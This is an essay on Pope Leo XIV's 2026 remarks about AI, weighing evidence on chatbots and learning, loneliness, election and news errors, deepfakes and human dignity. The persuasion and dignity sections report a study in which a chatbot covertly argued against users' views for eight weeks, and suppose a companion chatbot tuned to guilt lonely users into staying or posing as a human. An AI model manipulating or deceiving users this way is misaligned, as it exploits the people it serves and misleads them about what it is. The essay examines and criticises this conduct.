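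Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did test it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes their randomised trial, which they ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's model, and a third used a guarded tutor, also running on GPT-4 but instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI.

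KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results as percentages of the textbook group's. For example, suppose an average student in the textbook group solved 10 practice problems and then scored 60 on the test. Those two numbers are invented, but the percentage differences between the groups are the ones the article reports.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Change | Test score without AI | Change |
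|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 10 | – | 60 | – |
| Plain chatbot | 14.8 | +48% | about 50 | −17% |
| Guarded tutor | 22.7 | +127% | about 60 | none |

The student with the plain chatbot got almost five more problems right in practice, then lost ten points on the test. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". The student with the guarded tutor more than doubled her practice score but did as well on the test as she would have with a textbook. In both groups, practice scores became a poor measure of learning, so a student who judged by how well the session was going would have thought the plain chatbot was helping her.

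This experiment is close to a direct version of the pope's Indianapolis test, in which AI disappears tomorrow and the young person has to think without it. The plain-chatbot group failed the test, while the guarded group passed. Both groups had their tools for the same sessions, so a rule about hours would have treated them the same. They differed in whether the tool would give them the answer. This supports the view that disciplined use has to put purpose before quantity, but it is also evidence against leaving that discipline to students. The guarded group did not need more self-control, because the designers had removed the temptation. A student with a plain chatbot could imitate this by asking only for hints, but she would have to keep to that rule even when she could easily ask for the answer.

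The trial is limited evidence because it covered only a few weeks of maths at one school. It also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models solve school maths far more reliably, which should make them better tutors but also make students more tempted to copy from them. The harm seems to come from students skipping the effort, so there is no obvious reason to expect better models to remove it, but researchers should repeat the trial with current ones.

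AI might also affect students who never open a chatbot. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft follow-up by members of the same research group, tracked 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish private schools in 2025, according to the education think tank FutureEd. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. If he is right, even a disciplined student could learn less because of how her teacher uses AI.

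### Whether synthetic content deceives young people

The surveys provide the least evidence about deception, the part of the pope's claim that sounds most obviously true. Young people do encounter synthetic content. Common Sense Media found that 75% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had seen or used AI summaries in search results, and McClain and colleagues found that about four in ten teenagers had used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. Creating such material themselves may make young people harder to fool.

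The evidence on what young people believe about AI is more worrying. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and just 10% were sure of it. About half had heard from a school or teacher how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Children who think AI checks its facts have less reason to check them themselves, which makes them easier to deceive. This is still only a risk factor, because the survey measured what children believe about AI and not how often they are deceived. To measure deception, researchers would have to show young people real and fabricated pictures, videos and news items and count how often they were wrong, ideally comparing heavy users with light ones.

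Chatbots can also mislead people about what they are talking to. A quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 8% of all children aged 9 to 17, said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Some may mean only that it gives better advice than their classmates, which could well be true. Others may believe that the AI cares about them, and the pope's phrase "unreal world" seems to fit their case. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

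### Whether moderation helps

If harm grows with the amount of use, cutting down should reduce it. The best-known evidence that harm grows with use comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

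This result does not establish cause and effect, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may well use it for longer. There was also no group without a chatbot. The average participant was 40 years old and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so the result may not apply to a teenager who stays up late using one.

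Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the time people spent using AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. If so, a short daily limit might do little for someone who has already stopped asking other people for help. However, participants estimated their own daily time, which people do poorly, so measurement error may partly explain why the study found no link between daily time and the fall in loneliness.

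Their trial tested giving up AI altogether rather than using it in moderation. Two weeks after the trial let people use AI again, those who had gone without it for 14 days said they were using it less than the others, and they were still less lonely. Usage records that some participants shared showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance. A temporary fast may therefore help people use AI more moderately afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier trials that tested quitting social media, in which people who quit for a while did more offline and felt better.

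None of these experiments had teenagers set their own limit and then measured whether they kept it and were better off. That would be a more direct test of disciplined use, and it would not be hard to run. There is some reason to expect that many would struggle. Among children who use AI every day, 42% told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard. Of those who use it daily for homework, 28% already have trouble starting or finishing the work when they can't use it.

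### How much of the claim holds

The claim about learning has the best support, at least for chatbots that give out answers. A randomised trial found a clear loss in learning among students, though it covered only one school and one subject. There is also fair causal evidence that everyday AI use displaces a little human contact, at least among adults. The evidence on simulated relationships is mixed. People who rely on AI companions for months tend to be worse off, but in trials lasting a few weeks, companions neither cured loneliness nor made it worse. It is plausible that synthetic content deceives young people and that moderation helps, but both claims are largely untested here.

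Some users very likely end up in the unreal world the pope describes, but that is probably not a teenager's usual experience with a chatbot. Teenagers more often use one to look something up or do homework, and they don't enjoy it much. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, Britain, Canada and Turkey, and much of it is on adults, while the pope was speaking to young Brazilians. For them, the evidence supports rules about how to use AI, such as attempting the problem first or asking a friend before asking a chatbot, more than it supports time limits.

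## What it means for technology to serve truth

In the Fortaleza message, Leo XIV touched on truth mainly by speaking of the appearances and deception that displace it. In his letter for the Santiago seminar, which opened the next day, he said directly that every tool should serve truth.

### The letter to Santiago

The Santiago message is a greeting in Spanish that Cardinal Parolin addressed to the president of the Chilean bishops' conference, which posted it on its website. Catholic Culture's *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI* links to the letter and quotes two passages in English. In one, Parolin conveys the pope's encouragement to promote communication that safeguards human dignity and places "every tool at the service of truth and the common good". In the other, the pope asks the Holy Spirit to help the participants face the challenges of AI "with wisdom and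 responsibility", so that the Church's communication brings people together and helps to proclaim the Gospel. El Pregonero's *Papa León XIV* (2026), a reprint of the Spanish report by Vatican News, adds that the pope entrusted the seminar's results to the Virgin Mary and sent his blessing.

Vatican News gives the central phrase as "truth and the common good" in English, while its Spanish report paraphrases it as *la verdad y el bien* (truth and the good). In Catholic social teaching, "the common good" means the conditions that let people and groups flourish. "The good" is wider, since it also covers what one person does for another in private. Both versions include truth, so the difference matters little here.

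The English headline, in which technology "must serve truth", is further from the letter. The pope asks for communication that uses "every tool" to serve truth, so the duty falls on the people who communicate. Those tools include a parish bulletin and a radio transmitter as well as a chatbot. He was writing to church communicators and set no rule for AI developers. Two months earlier, in the encyclical, he had asked developers to build values into their systems, with transparency and responsibility towards the communities affected.

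The encyclical also complicates the letter's picture of technology as a set of tools that people need only use well. Leo argues that a system designed to treat some lives as less worthy is "not merely a tool", because its makers have already built in criteria that contradict human dignity. Communicators face a milder version of this problem every day. A diocesan press officer can write a truthful post, but the platform's ranking algorithm determines who sees it, and she has no say in what that algorithm promotes. She can therefore make the platform serve truth only to a limited extent.

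### What the speakers added

The seminar's theme was AI, but much of the programme covered other subjects. Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *Los desafíos de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) lists 11 sessions, not counting welcomes, Masses and coffee breaks. Only three have AI in their titles, all on the first day. One of these was a workshop on AI "at the service of" church communication, which is close to the pope's phrase. The other eight sessions included a discussion of public scrutiny and credibility in the media, a workshop on measuring the impact of digital publications, and one on the Catholic station Radio María's 30 years in Chile.

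Cardinal Fernando Chomali, the archbishop of Santiago, opened the seminar by proposing truth, goodness, beauty and usefulness as criteria for communication, the Davao Catholic Herald reports. He said that people who communicate this way would "build Jerusalem, not Babel", two images from the encyclical. Usefulness fits least easily with the other criteria. In the encyclical, Leo warns that democratic life weakens when people lose interest in what is true and settle for what seems useful or effective. If usefulness were the only test, a communicator could defend a false story of a miracle because it filled a church. Chomali surely didn't mean to allow that, but his criteria need truth to come first.

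The university's rector, Juan Carlos de la Llera, contrasted Babel with Pentecost, the day in the New Testament when the apostles preach and each foreigner in the crowd hears them in his own language. According to El Pregonero, he said Babel represented uniformity and self-sufficiency, while Pentecost represented a unity that values differences. He thought AI could serve either project, citing medical applications among its benefits and deepfakes, biased algorithms and new kinds of fraud among its risks. Better fact-checking would not solve the problem of uniformity. If hundreds of millions of people took their answers from the same few chatbots, their thinking could become more alike even if every answer were correct.

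Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and an official of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, gave the keynote on AI and spirituality. He argued that technology is no longer only a tool but has become a "mental, cultural and spiritual environment", so the debate cannot be limited to regulation and ethical norms. "Before the norm, interior discernment," he said. In the Jesuit tradition, discernment means examining in prayer where one's desires and impulses are leading. This is good advice for a communicator deciding whether to publish a flattering but half-confirmed story about the Church. It is much less help to a voter whose chatbot has given her the wrong registration deadline, because she needs someone to fix the product, and a rule may be the quickest way to get that.

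### Accuracy, honesty and the truth about the human person

Leo uses the word "truth" in at least three senses without separating them: the accuracy of a statement, the honesty of a speaker who isn't trying to mislead anyone, and what Christians believe God has shown about who human beings are and what they are for. The difference between accuracy and honesty matters when someone asks whether a chatbot serves truth, because a speaker can be honest but mistaken, or can deliberately mislead people using only true statements.

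Leo XIV's fullest treatment of accuracy and honesty is in his World Communications Day message of January 2026, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. He writes that systems which "present statistical probability as knowledge" offer at best approximations of the truth, and sometimes "outright delusions" (Leo XIV, 2026). The criticism rests on how a language model builds an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers further train the model to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. The probability of a sentence as text is related to the probability that it is true, but the two are different. Suppose a library changed its opening hours last month and nine out of ten web pages still give the old ones. For a model relying on those pages, the outdated hours are the more probable text.

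Statistical methods can produce knowledge, and Leo would go too far if he meant to deny this. Weather forecasters depend on them, and a mathematical proof that passes a formal check is correct even if a statistical model produced it. His better point is about how AI presents its answers. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tells people how much to rely on her forecast, while a chatbot can state a guess as confidently as a well-checked fact. As a remedy, he asks people in the message always to verify the sources that AI gives them. In the encyclical, he says that establishing facts takes verification, comparison of sources and responsible argument.

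In September, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, he made the broader claim that communication is getting faster but less truthful and that AI amplifies the problem, according to Cooperativa's *León XIV clama por que la tecnología no se convierta en instrumento* (2026). The comparison with the past is hard to test, because nobody knows how much of what people told each other in 1990 was false. The claim about AI is easier to accept, since AI has plainly made it easier to fake convincing text, pictures and voices.

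In his January message, Leo wants media companies to mark AI-generated or manipulated content clearly, be open about their sources, and put accuracy before the pursuit of attention. He asks developers to be transparent about the design principles behind their models. He holds that AI systems do not understand what they produce, so in his view a chatbot cannot be honest or dishonest as a person can. The duty to be honest belongs to the people who build it, publish its output or pass that output off as their own.

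Leo explains the truth about the human person mainly in the encyclical. Near its end, he tells readers to keep before them "the truth about God and humanity, just as Christ has revealed them". This truth includes the belief that God made each person in his image, for relationship with him and with others, and that people are therefore not the sole authors of themselves. Leo holds that reason can reach part of this without faith. He quotes Pope Francis, who wrote that murder is wrong because of a truth about human dignity "attained by the use of reason", and not merely because societies punish it.

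He connected this religious sense with technology on 22 May, a week after signing the encyclical, at a meeting with people who had attended a conference on the January message. As the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (2026) records, he quoted the New Testament wish that everyone "be saved" and "come to the knowledge of the truth", and said that this wish must shape how the Church uses and directs media, digital technology and AI. When he asks church communicators to put every tool at the service of truth, he very probably has this sense in mind along with the others.

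### Wrong answers about voting and the news

A confident wrong answer is the simplest failure of accuracy, and elections are a good way to test for it because the right answers are public. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked them about voting logistics, and in October 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

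Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got similar results through the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

With an error rate of 14%, many voters would get at least one wrong answer, because people rarely ask only one question. If a voter asked five, and each answer had an independent 14% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. Real errors probably cluster in certain states and topics, so the chance would be lower for most voters and much higher for a few.

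The gap between products matters for the pope's argument about probability. If the testers put the same number of questions to each chatbot, the four others must have averaged about 7 or 8%, less than a quarter of Claude's rate. All of these companies use language models, so the statistical method alone cannot explain the gap. The companies' other choices must matter, such as when a chatbot searches the web and whether it sends voters to an official site. This supports Leo's view that responsibility begins with the people who design the systems, and it weakens any suggestion that statistics alone produces errors at this rate.

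It is less clear whether anyone was dishonest. Nobody at these companies set out to give voters the wrong date, but a company that knows its product is often wrong about elections and still lets it present its answers as certain is misleading people about how far to trust it. Leo's complaint about probability presented as knowledge applies more to that case than to an ordinary mistake.

News has been a harder subject for chatbots. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Companies have since replaced the models behind those assistants, so these figures are a poor guide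 to today's error rates. The sourcing problems still matter because a correct answer can cite an article that doesn't support it, which leaves the reader unable to do the checking that the pope recommends.

### Labelled deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of someone doing or saying something they never did or said. Under Leo's January rule, publishers should label deepfakes. For example, a Chilean diocese might use AI to make its bishop appear to give his Easter message in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people. He never spoke those words in Mapudungun, but if he approves the video and an on-screen notice explains how the diocese made it, nobody is deceived. If the translation is good, the content is also accurate. Such a video would be rather close to de la Llera's picture of Pentecost.

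If a boy makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and labels it as AI-generated, the label makes the image honest but does almost nothing to reduce the wrong. In the January message, Leo condemns deepfakes that violate people's privacy and intimacy without their consent. He also calls faces and voices sacred because he believes they reflect God's love. This claim is about the person in the picture, regardless of whether viewers believe the picture. A labelling law could satisfy his demand for honesty and still leave the girl unprotected, so other rules have to protect her.

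A labeled fake video can also become deceptive, because anyone can crop out the label and repost it. The pope's call for education in media and AI is partly a response to this problem, though it puts a considerable burden on viewers.

### Persuasion with true facts

A chatbot can lead people to a conclusion using only accurate statements. Suppose its goal, or its owner's, is to get voters to oppose a new tax. It tells each user only facts that count against the tax, choosing the ones most likely to persuade that user. A barrister does much the same in court, but the jury knows whose side she is on and hears from the other side too. The chatbot's user, though, may think he is getting neutral advice.

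Leo wrote in January that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion" because they adapt continually to the person they are talking to. There is strong evidence that chatbots are persuasive, but weak evidence that they persuade covertly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

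*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. One likely reason is that people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails seldom raise the subject. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company produced it across millions of users.

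These results are a problem for the pope's emphasis on disclosure. If open persuasion is the more effective kind, telling users that they are talking to a machine set up to persuade them removes the deception but may leave most of the effect. To serve truth, a chatbot would then have to be accurate and labeled, and also give users the important facts on the other side, or at least offer them. Leo comes close to this view in the encyclical when he describes the truth of facts as relational, something people establish through trust and "an honest exchange with others".

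The same standard applies to the Church. Much of the Santiago participants' work is persuasion, and the pope asks them in the letter to help proclaim the Gospel. A Catholic chatbot would pass his test of honesty if it argued openly for the faith, but not if it posed as a neutral companion and waited for lonely users to mention their troubles before turning the conversation to religion, even if everything it told them were true.

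### Fiction

Fiction shows that truth means more than accuracy. A novelist describes events that never happened but deceives nobody, because readers know what a novel is. Jesus also taught through fiction. The pope preached at Castel Gandolfo on the parable of the pearl, in which a merchant sells everything he has to buy one. Christians think the parable conveys something true about what people should value most, whether or not any merchant ever did this.

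A chatbot that writes a bedtime story on request violates neither accuracy nor honesty. Someone who sells a machine-written novel under his own name deceives readers about who wrote it, but labelling the novel as machine-written would fix that. Leo would probably still object to the labelled novel. In January he complained of people becoming passive consumers of "unthought thoughts" and of anonymous products made without love. His concern there is human creativity and what readers receive from an author, so it would remain even if the AI industry were perfectly truthful.

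### Whose truth

People disagree about what is true, so a pope's request for tools that serve truth raises the question of whose truth he means. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist would each give a different account of what human beings are for, and Catholics also disagree among themselves. If "truth" includes the Church's teaching on marriage or abortion, asking every tool to serve it sounds to many people like asking their chatbot to take the Church's side.

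In the encyclical, Leo himself objects that those who control AI will impose their own moral vision, and writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". A critic can fairly ask why the same objection should not apply to bishops.

One reply is that people can share standards of accuracy and honesty without sharing the religious sense of truth. A Muslim or an atheist can agree with the pope about when the polls close and whether a publisher should label a fake video. Where they dispute the facts, they can often still agree on how to check them. Most of the practical demands in the January message require only this kind of agreement, including labels, open sources and teaching people to verify AI's answers. The pope also does not ask for an authority to decide what is true. He writes in the encyclical that truthful information does not come from "centralized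 or automated control", and that truth does not belong to those with power or influence. A secular government could follow nearly all of his advice on these points without adopting any of his theology.

The reply works well for newspapers, AI companies and regulators, but it is incomplete because accurate statements and honest speakers do not settle which facts matter. A welfare office could use an algorithm to rank applicants by how much they are likely to cost the state, publish the method and get every number right. The pope would object that the office is judging people by the wrong thing, and that objection depends on a claim about human dignity, which fact-checking cannot supply.

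The reply also does little for people who cannot recognize a falsehood. Catholic Moral Theology's commentary *The Encyclical* argues that the deepest problem is that people lack a comprehensive view of reality that would make false claims stand out. Its example comes from the critic Neil Postman, who described in 1992 how he used to tell colleagues about an invented study in which chocolate éclairs helped people lose weight. When he acted the part well, about two-thirds of them at least did not disbelieve him, because they had no picture of the world that made the story absurd. On this view, fixing AI's errors one at a time leaves the underlying problem in place, and universities should teach students to connect what they know.

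That argument is persuasive about education but less so about religion, because a good secular schooling can also give people a connected picture of the world. A comprehensive view can protect falsehoods as well as expose them. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have very coherent views in which every new fact confirms the plot. Coherence helps only if the view is roughly right and the person who holds it is willing to correct it.

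The people in Santiago need the religious sense because their job is to proclaim the Gospel, but having it does not make anyone accurate or honest. In the encyclical, Leo admits that Christian communities have not always been transparent or honest about facts, and writes of the "shame" of learning painful truths about members of the Church. He thanks the journalists who brought abuses to light. Some church leaders who taught that every person is sacred had hidden priests' abuse of children, and reporters exposed it by checking facts and publishing them. The pope adds that the Church must not wait for others to make it face such truths, which gives the communicators he wrote to a harder task than labelling their AI images.

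## What human dignity asks of artificial intelligence

In the Santiago message, the pope asked communicators to serve truth and protect human dignity, but he did not define dignity. Bishops and church press officers would have had a fair idea of what he meant. Other readers may not, because people use the word to describe a judge's manner in court, a peaceful death and the basis of human rights.

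### Four kinds of dignity

The most careful Catholic definition of human dignity is in *Dignitas Infinita* ("Infinite Dignity"), a 2024 declaration by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's office for doctrine. The Dicastery took five years to produce it. Its members found the first draft unsatisfactory, and Pope Francis later asked for more about poverty, migrants, human trafficking and war.

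The Dicastery distinguishes four meanings of dignity. Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing, and nobody can lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so someone who acts cruelly can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions, and existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives. For example, a murderer might share a filthy cell with five other men and have given up hope. He lost moral dignity through his crime, the prison denies him social dignity, and he sees no dignity in his own life, but he still has as much ontological dignity as anyone else.

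The pope must mainly mean ontological dignity. Strictly speaking, nobody can damage it, so safeguarding it means treating people as their worth requires, which includes giving them decent living conditions. The Dicastery traces this worth to God, who made every person in his image. It also argues that dignity cannot be a reward for gifts or qualities, because whoever granted it could take it away.

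*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, applies this definition to AI. It warns in paragraph 34 that comparing the two too closely may lead people to value one another for the work they can do. In paragraph 42, it adopts Francis's view that each person's intrinsic dignity must be "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies", and applies this view to everyone from developers to users.

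Leo returns to dignity throughout *Magnifica Humanitas*, and he has since cited the document in two speeches. *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), addressed to AI scientists, quotes paragraph 99 on what AI systems lack, including any knowledge of love or responsibility from within. It also quotes paragraph 161 on access to care and knowledge as a matter of justice, and cites paragraphs 198 to 200 for the rule that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), to Catholic legislators, he refers to paragraphs 95, 150 and 171 when he complains that algorithms determine who is seen and that workers' dignity comes second to optimising systems.

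### From equal worth to a prohibition

The argument that connects dignity with AI has three steps.

1. Every person has equal worth, which does not depend on performance.
2. Some uses of AI treat people merely as data, or merely as means to someone else's end.
3. Those uses are therefore wrong, even when they are efficient.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A government could count everyone equally and still let a system wrongly ruin ten people to save money for a thousand others. To rule this out, dignity has to be a worth that nobody may trade away, as well as one that everyone has equally. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* adds this condition in paragraph 54, which states that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency.

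Immanuel Kant defended a similar principle in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. He argued that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. The principle still allows people to use one another as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to this for pay and can resign. A swindler uses his victim merely as a means, since she could not agree to the scheme if she understood it.

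Kant and the Church give different reasons for this worth. Kant bases it on the capacity to reason and to live by moral laws one gives oneself, so newborn babies and people with severe dementia are difficult cases for him. The Dicastery also writes of a "rational nature", but holds that people who cannot use their reason still have that nature and, with it, complete dignity.

Treating a person as data is wrong when the people in charge act as if the data were all there is to her. A laboratory that measures a patient's blood sugar also treats her as data, but only for a few minutes, and she is glad of it. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's office for human development, made much the same point at the encyclical's launch, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). He said that human beings always transcend "the sum of their achievements,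 their data profiles" and any technical simulation of them.

### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman with a bad back applies for a disability benefit. A program finds that her file resembles claims officials rejected in the past and refuses her by email without giving a reason. The office does not treat her as an end, because she has a case to make and nobody will hear it, though it does not use her as a means either. This is wrong under the dignity principle, even if the program is usually right and the savings go to other claimants.

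That verdict concerns the procedure and leaves other questions open. Using a program that checked her income against a published limit, told her the result and let her appeal to an official would be more respectful than leaving her claim to a tired clerk who refused half his files unread. It is also unclear how to weigh errors. If officials wrongly refuse 10 claimants in 100 and a program wrongly refuses 5, keeping the officials leaves five more people in every hundred without money they are owed, and it would be odd to do that for the sake of their dignity. It is probably sensible to let the program approve claims and have a person examine every refusal. That costs more, and a finance ministry can't use a principle about human worth to work out how much more to pay.

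Having officials involved is not enough either. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality as a warning sign for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often demanding that they repay all the benefits they had received. Much of the cruelty came from the rules and the people who enforced them.

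### A weapon that selects its own targets

Leo is firmest about weapons. In his October speech, he recalled that Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no one should ever let a machine choose to take a human life. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI* reports that Leo gave a similar warning in August to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration.

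A drone could search a district for men who move like fighters and kill them without human approval. One of them may be carrying a tripod, not a rifle. Even if it is a rifle, nobody has judged that this man should die. In the English text of the October speech, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, Leo warns that a person on a "target list" may become "a mere data point". The Vatican's Italian text refers to a list of suspects. The difference matters because the police can question a suspect and let him go.

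The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since machines don't panic or take revenge. If he is right, a drone might kill five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, and the equal worth of those civilians would count in favour of the drone. Leo therefore needs the further premise, found in paragraphs 39 and 44 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, that only human beings are moral agents, so a human being must bear responsibility for a decision. On this view, it is wrong to kill a man when nobody has taken responsibility for judging that the killing was justified. This is a serious claim, but if Arkin is right, following it in this example would mean five more civilian deaths, and people who defend a ban on autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should admit that. They also have arguments that do not depend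 on dignity, such as how cheap mass killing could become.

The principle gives no reason to object to a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, and it plainly rules out the drone. Weapons that a human supervises only nominally fall between the two. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Leo requires oversight to be "effective, informed and responsible", which 36 seconds would rarely allow, but he does not say how much time or information would be enough.

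### A companion for a lonely person

An 82-year-old widower who rarely leaves his flat talks to a chatbot every evening. He knows it is a program and pays for it from his pension. Research is mixed on whether such companions relieve loneliness or deepen it, so suppose this one cheers him up for an hour and changes little else.

If a company tunes a chatbot to sound hurt whenever a lonely man says goodnight, so that he stays longer and keeps paying, it is using his loneliness merely as a means. The same is true if it lets him believe that he is talking to a real woman. *Antiqua et nova* calls it a grave ethical violation to pass AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes (paragraph 62).

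If the company is honest, nobody deceives the widower, and he has chosen how to spend his evenings. Taking the chatbot away to protect his dignity would override the judgement of a competent adult. In paragraph 63, the Vatican worries mainly that AI can only simulate a relationship, and that people who substitute it for other people are left with "a lifeless image". This may well be true, but it is a claim about what a good life contains, and it does not follow from the equal worth of persons alone. The Vatican also accepts there that AI can do good when it helps people connect with each other, as a chatbot would if it encouraged the widower to phone his sister.

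Someone may still be failing him. If his children bought him the chatbot so they could stop visiting, they are the ones treating him as a problem to solve.

### A diagnostic system that outperforms doctors

*Antiqua et nova* accepts in paragraph 9 that AI can exceed human ability in medical diagnosis. Suppose a hospital's doctors detect early cancer in 80 of every 100 patients who have it, and its new system detects it in 95, with no more false alarms. Dignity is then a reason to use the system, because the 15 extra patients matter as much as anyone else, and the doctors' pride in their skill is no reason to miss those cancers. The doctors lose no worth by being worse than a machine at reading scans, since nobody's worth depends on that skill.

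Patients are still entitled to a person who explains the result, listens to them and answers for mistakes. Leo thinks medicine should consider questions of human dignity, and in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025) he thanked the organisers of a congress on AI and medicine for choosing "the challenge of human dignity" as their topic.

Whether a doctor should be able to overrule the system is less obvious. Leo wants humans to oversee decisions that affect life, and a diagnosis can determine whether a patient lives. But suppose the doctors are usually wrong when they disagree with the system, so that their corrections reduce the number of patients diagnosed early from 95 to 90. One solution is for doctors to check the system's results over time and stop using it if the results get worse, without second-guessing every scan. Clinical trials, rather than reflection on human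 worth, can establish whether that is safe.

Paragraph 161 of the encyclical matters most where there are few doctors. In a district without a radiologist, patients have nobody to read their scans if they can't use an AI system. A health ministry that kept a good system out of such a district to preserve human contact would be failing the people who live there.

### Whether dignity is too vague to use

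Most of the practical demands in these cases were for explanations, appeals, honesty, consent and someone to hold responsible, and people can make them all without using the word "dignity". The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made this criticism in *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*. She argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either restate more precise ideas, chiefly respect for persons and their autonomy, or are mere slogans.

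The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in 2008 in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an essay for *The New Republic* about a volume from President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He argued that dignity is relative, because standards differ between times and places, and that people readily trade it for other things, as when they agree to a colonoscopy. He also argued that dignity can be harmful, because repressive rulers like to invoke it, and that autonomy would be a better principle.

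The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith concedes part of this, writing that the phrase is open to many interpretations and potential ambiguities. It therefore separates the four kinds of dignity, and this distinction answers Pinker's example. A patient having a colonoscopy may feel undignified, but she keeps her equal worth, and a doctor who mocked her would still wrong her.

Macklin could still say that "equal worth" is only respect for persons again. In everyday cases she is mostly right, and a hospital committee will make more progress by asking whether a patient consented than by asking whether a procedure is dignified. Dignity is more useful when the person cannot consent. A woman with advanced dementia has little autonomy left, yet a care home that published videos of her in the bath would seriously wrong her. Macklin might reply that respect for persons protects her too, but then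 the two ideas are so close that the dispute is largely about which word to use.

The law offers better evidence that dignity is not too vague to use. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and Germany's constitution of 1949 makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if it saved more lives than it took. Leo's argument rules out the same kind of trade. "Reasonable" is also a vague word, and judges have made it usable case by case.

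Other judgments support Pinker's objection. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing, ruling that it offended human dignity. The performer, Manuel Wackenheim, had fought the ban because it took away his living. An official who wanted to take away the widower's chatbot could cite that judgment. The objection is strongest when someone invokes dignity against the wishes of the person it is supposed to protect, and much weaker when dignity limits what a state or company may do to people who never agreed to it.

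### Whether dignity depends on belief in God

Pinker also complained that the council's volume leaned heavily on religious, and especially Catholic, ideas. The same complaint applies to the pope. Someone who does not believe that God made people in his image has no obvious reason to accept a idea of human worth that rests on that belief, and a parliament that represents people of many religions and none should hesitate to base laws on it.

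The Dicastery answers that human dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". That is an assertion, but one can argue for it. If a person's worth depended on ability, babies and people with severe dementia would matter less than healthy adults, and people would come to matter less than machines as AI systems overtook them at one task after another. Almost everyone, whatever their religion, rejects both conclusions, and so has a reason to reject the idea that worth depends on ability.

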